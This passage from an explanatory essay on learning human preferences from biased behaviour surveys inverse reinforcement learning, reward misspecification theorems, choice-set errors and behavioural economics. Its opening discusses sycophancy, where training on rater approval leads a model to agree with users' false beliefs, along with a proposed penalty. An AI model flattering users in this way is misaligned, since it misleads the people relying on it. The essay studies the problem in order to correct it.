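They suggest that raters might favour agreement because they like answers that seem supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. They haven't tested this prediction.

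As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement also changes the model's other behaviour as little as possible. In the muscle example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20%. To apply the penalty, developers have to detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong. They can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but they can't look up whether a rater who prefers an encouraging review of a poem is biased or just likes encouragement.

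## Can an AI learn people's biases from data?

A learner can estimate the strength of a bias that someone has already described. Evans and colleagues built a model of false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in which a person usually takes the action with the highest expected value. The person divides any reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so a larger k means more impatience. The model covers both naive planners, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, and sophisticated planners, who do.

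Suppose Alice, a naive planner with k = 1, is going out for lunch. One branch of a doughnut shop is three steps away. A second branch is four steps away, on the road to a vegetarian café, which is six steps away. A doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the café 14. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 14/7 = 2 and the nearer doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. Outside the second branch, a doughnut has a value of 6 and the café 14/3, or about 4.7, so she goes in. A sophisticated planner might have taken a longer route to avoid the second branch.

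A learner can use this walk to infer Alice's preferences. If Alice had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch. A learner that knew k and the value of a doughnut could conclude that the café is worth between 10.5 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she wouldn't have set out for it, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the doughnut. In practice the learner knows neither number, so it considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, and gives each a probability according to how well that combination predicts the walk.

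Often several explanations fit the same behavior, and the model keeps them all as possibilities. If someone reaches the café by a long route that passes a closed noodle shop, they may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of walks like these, the model's three most likely explanations were also the three most common. People agreed less about the diner who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of 50 judges, 54% thought this diner preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

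The diners were fictional, so nobody could check whether the model or the judges were right about them. But the optimistic scenario only requires a learner to judge roughly as people do, and the model did that fairly well. The researchers helped it a lot by choosing the biases and by allowing for random mistakes but not for someone who tends to pick what they like least, which rules out the negated reading.

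More recent work fits other named biases in the same way. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a person's actions in a navigation task to estimate how quickly their memory fades, assuming that they act optimally on what they still believe. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated drivers who plan using only the objects they notice. From 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers, its method recovered how strongly a driver tended to overlook ice or traffic cones. It did worse with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually noticed them whatever their habits. The bias therefore had little effect on the drives the method learned from, but it could still matter on other roads.

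Banerjee and colleagues also tried explaining one ice-blind driver with standard IRL, which assumes that the driver sees everything. Even when it could adjust the noise, the discounting and a bonus for driving on ice, it reproduced the driving poorly. This is compatible with the theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour, because the theorem allows any planner. Once a learner assumes one kind of planner, data can show that the assumption is wrong. However, the researchers gave their own method the true rewards and left learning rewards and attention together to future work.

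### Learning the planner itself

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the whole planner, so that nobody would have to specify the bias in advance. Their network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what a person with those rewards would do.

Shah and his coauthors assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Taken literally, this excludes very little, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for every map. Shah said on the podcast AXRP in 2020 that he couldn't state the assumption formally. In the code, it meant using the same neural network for all maps, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules rather than a separate one for each map. Simplicity doesn't exclude the negated reading, so the learner also needed one of two further assumptions.

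One assumption was that the learner knows what the person wants on some of the maps. The learner trains its planner on those maps, freezes it, and then searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour on the others. The other assumption was that the person is close to optimal. The learner first trains its planner to imitate simulated optimal behaviour and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit what the person did. Because the planner starts out rational, it is unlikely to end up pursuing the opposite of the person's rewards.

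The experiments used simulated people on random 14×14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated person planned optimally and five had biases:

- a naive hyperbolic discounter
- a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter
- a myopic planner, who looked only a few steps ahead
- an overconfident planner, who underestimated the risk of slipping
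- an underconfident planner, who overestimated it

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule, which made twelve in all. The learner received 8,000 examples of each one's behaviour. When some rewards were known, 7,000 of the examples included them, and the learner had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the average score over all twelve simulated people. It also gives separate averages for those with and without noise, calculated from the paper's individual results.

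| How the learner modelled planning | All twelve | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from maps with known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Learned, with no rational start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour, then fixed | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on optimal behaviour, then fixed | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
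| Exact calculation, assuming optimal behaviour | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

Without the rational start, the learner had the problem described by the impossibility result: it predicted behaviour well but learned useless rewards. On new maps, its planner and rewards together predicted 72.4% of the optimal planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the rational start, so a developer who judged the two versions by their predictions would have picked the one with worse rewards. Its rewards scored 2.6%, about the same as random rewards. The score was identical for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the network had put everything it learned into the planner and nothing into the rewards, as in the indifferent reading of the woman's snacks.

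### Did learning the planner help?

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. Learning the planner did better on average than fixing it in advance when both used the same kind of network. But a network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the two learned planners scored 86.9% and 88.5%. The researchers concluded that the loss from approximation "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases.

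The averages make learning look better than that, since both learned planners beat the exact calculation's 71.9%. But the exact calculation's average was low because of noise rather than bias. It treated every mistake as deliberate, so it scored only 8.7% on the person whose only fault was random error. It also ignored biases, yet it scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on the five people who had a bias and no noise. An exact calculation that allowed for noise might have beaten every method in the table, but the researchers didn't report one.

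The biases probably did so little harm because, as Shah and colleagues suggest, the learner mostly needed to find the best square, which even a biased person reveals by eventually going there and staying. Modelling the bias mattered more for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. When the learner knew what the person wanted on other maps, it scored 98.5% and 98.8% on them. When it instead assumed the person was near-optimal and started from a rational planner, it scored 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming Boltzmann behaviour.

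The experiment seems to give only limited support to the optimistic scenario. Assuming that people are nearly rational raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%, but each simulated person was a program with a separate reward function and planner. Their preferences and biases were therefore separable by construction, whereas in the pessimistic scenario people's are not. A failure would have been more informative, since it would have shown that learners can't separate the two even when a clean boundary exists. The version with known rewards also used 7,000 labelled examples, while in the optimistic scenario a small set is enough.

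It is also unclear where known rewards would come from. Shah told Filan that this version was unrealistic. Filan mentioned the economics trick of paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. That holds only if people weigh small chances in proportion to their size, and failing to do so is one of the biases a learner might need to discover.

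Filan also suggested that if people have too many biases to list, it may be best to assume Boltzmann rationality. By then Shah mostly agreed. He said a usable model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that the Boltzmann formula does both. He still expected a Boltzmann model to treat systematic errors as preferences.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

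In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a learner can infer more about a person's preferences from some irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, if it models the irrationality correctly.

Suppose someone can take a snack or go without, and the snack is worth 1, 2 or 3 to her. If she is perfectly rational, she takes it every time, so the learner can't tell which value is right. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so the learner can work out the value after enough observations.

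Chan and colleagues express this as mutual information, the amount by which seeing a person's policy π reduces uncertainty about their reward function R:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the learner's uncertainty about R before it sees the policy, and H(R | π) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the three values are equally likely, H(R) is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The rational policy is the same for all three, so it provides 0 bits. The Boltzmann policy provides all 1.6 bits because her behaviour under it varies with her preferences.

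The learner needs the correct β, though. If her β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it will infer that a snack worth 1 to her is worth 2.

Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In a driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars in much the same way, however much they cared about speed. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, while the rest merged. Observing a short-sighted driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about how much the driver cared about speed, while observing a driver who planned further ahead removed almost none. In small random problems, Chan and colleagues found that each irrationality they tried, except one based on loss aversion, was at some strength more informative than perfect rationality.

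*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a related conclusion about yes-or-no decisions in which the person lacks some of the facts. The more uncertain the person is, the easier it is to infer how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other, even if they don't decide optimally. Someone who is always sure of the answer never has to choose which mistake to risk, so their decisions don't reveal how they weigh the two.

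These results remove one reason for pessimism by showing that a biased choice can still carry plenty of information about preferences. They don't show that a learner can extract that information without already having a good model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength.

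### From simulated people to real ones

Chan and colleagues simulated their subjects because researchers can't give a real person one chosen bias and have no independent record of the person's true reward function. They could ask the person, but they would have to assume the answers were unbiased. Researchers could therefore find it hard to tell a method that works perfectly on real people from one that gives wrong answers with high confidence.

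Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used real behaviour to jointly learn people's rewards and a limit on their planning. Their data came from 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method assumes that each person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. It learns several planners with different horizons and then learns how to mix them in each situation.

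The method predicted people's actions in new episodes better than standard IRL did. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 64.7% for the pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for the drivers. The learned rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten types of situation compared, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. The method thus treated much of the waiting as a way of getting across safely, not as something people wanted for its own sake.

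Better prediction doesn't mean that these rewards are right, as Shah and colleagues' 2.6% result shows. A network that copied people without inferring any rewards predicted them even better, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The more realistic planner also changed the inferred preferences only modestly. For the pedestrians, the new rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with those from standard IRL, compared with about 0.80 between two training runs of the new method.

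Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence in questionnaires. Pedestrians whose planning horizon varied less between situations reported more anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for game score. More impulsive drivers changed their horizon more when they came up behind another car. That result was stronger, though the measure of this change was only weakly reproducible between training runs. These correlations give some reason to think the method detected something real about how people plan, but they don't show whether it inferred people's preferences correctly.

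Researchers can get around the missing record by assigning people goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, asked people to build particular houses in the video game Minecraft. Because the researchers knew each goal, they could train a model of how people act when pursuing one, including their mistakes. They then used this model to train an assistant that has to work out what an unfamiliar house should look like from the player's actions. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, saw the player remove a single block, and removed the rest of the excess itself.

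With this assistant, participants needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. This shows that the known-rewards assumption can work with real people, and it is the best evidence here for the optimistic scenario in a narrow domain. The method relies on the normative assumption that participants really wanted to build the house they were assigned. That is reasonable in an experiment, but nobody can assign people tastes or life plans, so the method doesn't extend easily to the preferences that are hardest to learn.

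### Watching or intervening

More observation may not help if a learner can't see what a person experienced. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses someone who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, as a gambler chooses between slot machines. Suppose a machine pays out half the time, but the gambler misremembers 40% of the losses as wins. To the gambler, the machine then seems to pay out 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. The paper proves that this gambler behaves exactly like an unbiased one at a machine that really pays out 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore do no better than guess which gambler is which, however long they watch.

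An observer who also saw the payouts could tell the bias from the preference. The theorem therefore supports the pessimistic scenario only for learners with limited information, such as a recommender system that records what people choose but not how their choices turn out.

Another solution is for the observer to intervene. In simulations, the observer made one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users soon gave up on it, but users with confirmation bias, who discount evidence against what they already believe, kept choosing it. The observer could reliably tell the two groups apart within 16 to 27 rounds. The same test can fail to detect a fixed misperception that doesn't depend on the person's beliefs, so the observer needs some idea of which bias to look for.

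Biechy and colleagues haven't tried this on people, and they warn that 16 forced failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, using counter-evidence they can verify, and say that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes to test someone.

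## How accurate must the model of human error be?

Any model of human error will be at least slightly wrong, whether psychologists write it or a learner estimates it from data. This may not matter much if a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct preferences. But if a tiny flaw can reverse the inferred preferences, improving the model may never make it safe to rely on. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem in support of each possibility. The two theorems roughly correspond to the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

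They describe a person's preferences with a set of numbers θ, such as the value of each outcome. The learner assumes a model of how someone with any given θ would choose, and infers the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. The reward error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ. To measure the error in the model, Hong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

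KL = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a)), summed over all actions a

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is its probability under the learner's model. The divergence is zero if P and Q are equal for every action, and becomes large if the person often takes actions that are very unlikely under the model.

### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

The pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any model and any set of observed choices, there could be a person who fits the model almost perfectly, in every situation and for every θ, but whose true preferences are far from the ones the learner infers.

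Their example has a single choice, a number a between 0 and 1. Suppose this is the share of cake on a plate of cake and fruit that the woman in the office orders. Her reward is

r(a) = a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

This is highest when a = θ, so θ is the share of cake she wants. The learner assumes that she follows the Boltzmann rule, and she does, with one exception. If she wants almost no cake (θ below 0.001), she is a billion times more likely than the rule predicts to order a plate from one narrow range near a = 1. If that range is only 10⁻¹⁵ wide, she orders from it less than once in a million times, so the learner's model describes her behavior almost perfectly. But if the learner's only observation is one of those orders, it will infer that she wants nearly pure cake, whereas a learner that knew about the exception would infer that she wants nearly pure fruit.

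The theorem's lower bound on the reward error, half the largest possible squared distance, is slightly too strong. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most 0.25, a quarter of the maximum. The construction does show that the estimate can be wrong by at least half the range, which is still a large error.

Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the data. They tried to exclude unlucky datasets by requiring every observed action to be the person's single most likely one. But when the range of actions is continuous, even the most likely action can lie in a region the person almost never chooses from.

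### When a better model gives better preferences

The optimistic theorem limits the average reward error over the datasets that a person might produce:

average reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the right covers the situations the person actually encounters. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. If you plot the logarithm of the probability of a choice against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c, so it can't have two peaks or a flat stretch. People with different preferences behave noticeably differently when c is large, but if c is close to zero, very different preferences can produce almost the same behaviour, and the bound guarantees little.

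The earlier example of biased raters illustrates the theorem. Answer A is better than answer B by 1, but B's confidence adds 2 to its apparent quality, so the learner infers a gap of −1. The squared error is 4 and the KL divergence is 0.46. If confidence adds only 0.2, the learner infers a gap of 0.8, and both measures fall by a factor of roughly 100, the squared error to 0.04 and the divergence to about 0.004.

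Log-concavity fails if a choice becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues consider it natural to assume this doesn't happen, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. But they give a simple counterexample on a 3×3 grid. For someone in the centre square, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so a learner that sees the person go up can't tell whether θ is low or high.

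They also derived bounds for two specific biases, false beliefs about the dynamics (where each action leads) and short-sightedness. They represent short-sightedness with a discount factor γ, where a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value, so a lower γ means less patience. In both cases, the KL divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in one of their experiments, the bound for false beliefs is 75,000 times the error in the believed probabilities. An error of 0.01 therefore gives a bound of 750.

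The experiments were more encouraging than these constants. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or go past lava to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and others were short-sighted. Small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in its estimate of the goal's value.

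Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. The learner had to infer the pad's position using a model that mixed this network with a near-optimal player. The closer the mixture was to the human network, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This is useful evidence about a natural bias, but the learner had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved its model by moving it directly towards the true human policy.

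A real learner wouldn't know which direction that was. Both theorems assume that exactly one θ fits the data best under the correct model of the person. Hong and colleagues treat whether the reward can be identified as a separate question. Armstrong and Mindermann answered that it can't, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal which model is correct. The learner also can't measure its progress with the KL divergence in the bound, since calculating it requires the true θ. The optimistic theorem is therefore a good reason to improve models of human error, but the improvements have to come from labels, psychology or some other normative assumption.

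### Which errors leave the conclusion intact?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked exactly which errors a learner with unlimited data can tolerate. They analysed three common models of human choice: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. In the third, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their own choices unpredictable. This favours plans that survive a mistake, such as taking a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with tight connections.

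| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policy unchanged | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

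A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can thus find the best policy even for someone with a mild bias, as long as the bias doesn't make a worse action their most common one. If the woman at the cake trolley is giving in to temptation, this guarantee doesn't cover her, because she takes the worse snack every time.

The table also assumes that the learner knows the person's discount factor and the dynamics. If the learner is even slightly wrong about either, none of the three models can guarantee the correct optimal policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that the learned reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one even when the error is small, as they had presumed it would be in 2023.

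Skalse and Abate measured how close two reward functions are using the STARC distance, which first removes any differences that can't affect the ranking of policies and then scales both reward functions to the same size. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that the rankings are exactly opposite. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a learner that picked a reward function at random could expect an error of roughly 0.5. Skalse and Abate showed that no discrepancy in the discount factor or the dynamics is small enough to guarantee an error below 0.5.

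### A loan that only some people notice

A small numerical example illustrates their argument. Suppose someone can travel to a destination directly or through a town. One possible reward function adds 900 for arriving in the town and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later, like a loan with interest. A person with a discount factor of 0.90 values the loan at 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so they behave the same way whether or not their reward function includes it.

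With a discount factor of 0.89, the loan is worth 900 − 890 = 10, which is enough to reverse a close decision between the two routes. A larger loan could reverse any decision. If the learner wrongly uses 0.89, two reward functions that fit this person's behaviour equally well now recommend different routes, and whichever one the learner infers could be wrong.

Assuming the wrong dynamics causes a similar problem. Suppose that on a slippery grid, moving right takes you straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Someone on this grid would behave identically under both. On a grid where nobody slips, the first reward function favours going right and the second penalises it.

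*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the ambiguity left by the standard models is harmless if the AI uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. The reward isn't guaranteed to remain suitable in a new environment. This matters for an AI that acts for someone, because its actions rarely have the same effects as that person's.

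Skalse and Abate also considered small, arbitrary changes in observed behaviour. Someone who barely prefers fruit and someone who barely prefers cake both choose almost at random under the Boltzmann rule, so a slight change in the observed frequencies can make one look like the other. The STARC distance between their preferences is 1. That distance may overstate the harm, because someone who barely cares loses little from getting the wrong snack. But someone with strong preferences who chooses very carelessly would behave the same way and could lose a lot.

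### Why the two groups disagree

Hong et al. and Skalse and Abate studied some of the same biases, including wrong discount factors and false beliefs about dynamics. The two groups reached different conclusions mainly because they asked for different guarantees.

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the reward error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a function far from the original, even though it implies the same preferences. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be very close together and imply opposite preferences. The STARC distance avoids both problems. The choice of distance mattered less in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because the unknown was a single meaningful quantity, such as the value of a goal.

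The range of reward functions the learner considers possible probably matters more. Skalse and Abate usually allow any reward function, including strange ones that give reward early and take it back later. Hong and colleagues' learner knew almost everything about the reward in advance, so it had no such pattern to overlook. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition ever carries a reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policy is best. But a restriction only helps if the person's true reward function satisfies it, and assuming that it does is another normative assumption.

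The two sets of theorems are compatible. Adding a loan that the person values at zero changes θ but leaves all their choice probabilities the same. The curve in the log-concavity assumption is then flat in that direction, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. Their optimistic result requires the learner to have already excluded alternative reward functions that give the same choice probabilities.

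Skalse and Abate's results also concern the worst case. A guarantee fails if the learner would badly misread even one reward function, however well it would do with nearly all the others. Their work is a strong argument against trusting a learned reward function just because the model behind it seems realistic. It doesn't show that small errors usually have large effects, and the experiments with simple rewards suggest they often don't.

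### Good predictions from a wrong model

Shah and colleagues' experiment showed that a learner can predict behaviour well and still infer useless rewards. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans explain how in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A learner that understands the goal could reach 100%, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%, making it look worse than the first learner.

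Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone much like the graduate student, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. After six days of waiting, a learner that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to the person valuing finishing less than avoiding a day's work. When the person did the task, this learner attributed the whole sequence to random mistakes, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about finishing.

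Wrong assumptions about what a person knows can mislead a learner just as badly, as with the closed noodle shop. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that doesn't allow for forgetting may conclude that the person intends to keep resetting them.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that, in real life, the details of someone's behaviour would reveal their goal. For example, a student working towards an exam studies differently from one who simply enjoys the reading. They accept this as reasonable but point to the history of language modelling, where simple models that predicted each word from the previous few did better than models based on grammatical structure. A model with the right mechanism can therefore predict less accurately than one without it. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which in their first example would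 mean giving day 100 much more weight than the other 99.

### Options that the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

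In simulations, Freedman and colleagues had a person demonstrate the best route they knew across a grid with patches of lava, while the robot assumed a different set of possible routes. They measured the robot's regret, meaning how much worse it performed than a robot that knew the person's real options. The mistake often made no difference, and the median regret was zero for every type of error they tested. When the person's real options and the robot's assumed set both included the best route, the errors of assuming too many options and assuming too few cancelled out on average.

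The results were worse when the person didn't know the best route. If the robot's set included all of the person's options along with the better route, the mean regret was 0.23. If the person also had options that the robot didn't know about, the mean rose to 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7. In such cases the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the woman likes cake less than fruit or yoghurt, but takes it because the only other snack on the office trolley is stale doughnuts. An assistant that doesn't know about the doughnuts, and believes that fruit and yoghurt were on the trolley, will conclude that cake is her favourite.

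Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. This wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to include a pack that the shopper never noticed. Asking her which packs she saw might help more, and the researchers propose that robots check their assumptions with people in this way.

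### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Developers can also reduce the mismatch by influencing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), using short clips of a delivery game. In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

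A learner can interpret people's comparisons of such clips in at least two ways. It usually assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total score. It can instead assume that they prefer the clip with the lower regret, meaning the one whose moves sacrifice less of the score the vehicle could eventually achieve. The two assumptions can favor different clips. For example, a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may score more during the clip than one that heads straight there, but its decisions are worse.

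The researchers tried to move people towards each rule and compared their answers with those of a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Shift towards total score | Shift towards low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total score or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people to apply the rule | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
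| Gave the same training, then used a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Showing the numbers is impractical outside an experiment, because developers would already need to know the reward function they want to learn. The other methods don't have this problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the regret training didn't carry over to the new game because the training was tiring. The control group already tended to favour low regret, which also left less room for improvement.

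In most cases, the learner inferred better reward functions from the influenced answers. But the group trained to use the total score in the original game gave answers that followed the rule more closely and led to worse reward functions. In a version of the game with random teleportation, rewording the question didn't significantly move people towards the intended rule, and one wording moved them significantly towards a rule it wasn't meant to encourage. The difference between the rules largely disappears when raters judge a single chatbot answer, so the method is likely to be more useful for training AI systems on longer tasks.

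Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people use their reward function when answering, but not the reward function itself. Their experiments can't show whether this would be true of people's own preferences, because the participants judged the clips by a scoring system the researchers had taught them.

The new questions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making", instead of which path people preferred. Asked about her snacks, the woman in the office might honestly answer "cake" to the first question and "fruit" to the second. A learner could use either answer if it took into account which question she was asked. But if the developers picked one wording because it suited their algorithm and treated the answer as what she wants, they would have decided before she answered whether the cake was a mistake.

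To test whether the wording of a question reveals or changes what people want, researchers could ask people about choices that matter to them, using several wordings, and compare the reward functions that a learner infers. If the reward functions agreed, the wording would probably have made existing preferences easier to infer. If they disagreed, the questions might have changed people's preferences, or people might not have had settled preferences beforehand.

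## Do people have settled preferences beneath their mistakes?

Nearly every method described so far assumes that people have settled preferences, even if a learner struggles to find them. Economists have long argued about whether this is true. They usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but experiments show that people often make inconsistent choices.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others received a mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so they faced the same options. Being given the mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly,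 but that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Liking different things at different times of day might explain the choices of the woman in the office, but it wouldn't explain these workers' choices, because they were choosing for the same future moment. The experiment doesn't show which choice was the mistake, however.

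Some mistakes are easier to identify. Households often fail to buy from the cheapest energy supplier, although the suppliers all sell the same product. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so we can rank the suppliers by price without relying on what households choose. No such ranking exists for mugs and money, or for apples and chocolate bars.

### Discarding suspect choices

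Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a more cautious method that doesn't try to uncover hidden preferences. It separates the options from the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. Examples are the time of choosing and exposure to an anchor. The analyst can first discard suspect choices, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated. The analyst then ranks option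 x above option y if, in the remaining choices, the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose the office offers fruit, cake and stale doughnuts. The woman picks fruit over cake in the morning and cake over fruit in the afternoon. She takes a doughnut only when there is nothing else.

| Choices the analyst keeps | Fruit or cake | Fruit or doughnut | Cake or doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Unranked | Fruit | Cake |
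| Morning only | Fruit | Fruit | Cake |
| Afternoon only | Cake | Fruit | Cake |

If the analyst keeps every choice, fruit and cake are unranked because the person sometimes picks fruit over cake and sometimes cake over fruit. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a case with this structure. Some people would trust the earlier choice because the person made it at a distance from the temptation. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this, and they are willing to leave the options unranked.

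The method handles anchoring in the same way. If someone would pay $20 for a keyboard after hearing a low number and $50 after hearing a high one, the method ranks the keyboard above $15 and below $60, but doesn't rank it against $35. A weaker anchoring effect would leave a narrower range of prices unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel proved that, under their rankings, a series of strict improvements can't lead back to the starting point. Among methods that never overrule a choice the analyst has kept, theirs ranks the most pairs. But because it never overrules these choices, it can't identify any of them as a mistake. To call the afternoon cake a lapse, the analyst must first discard the afternoon choices, and the decision to do so is a normative assumption.

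### The inner rational agent

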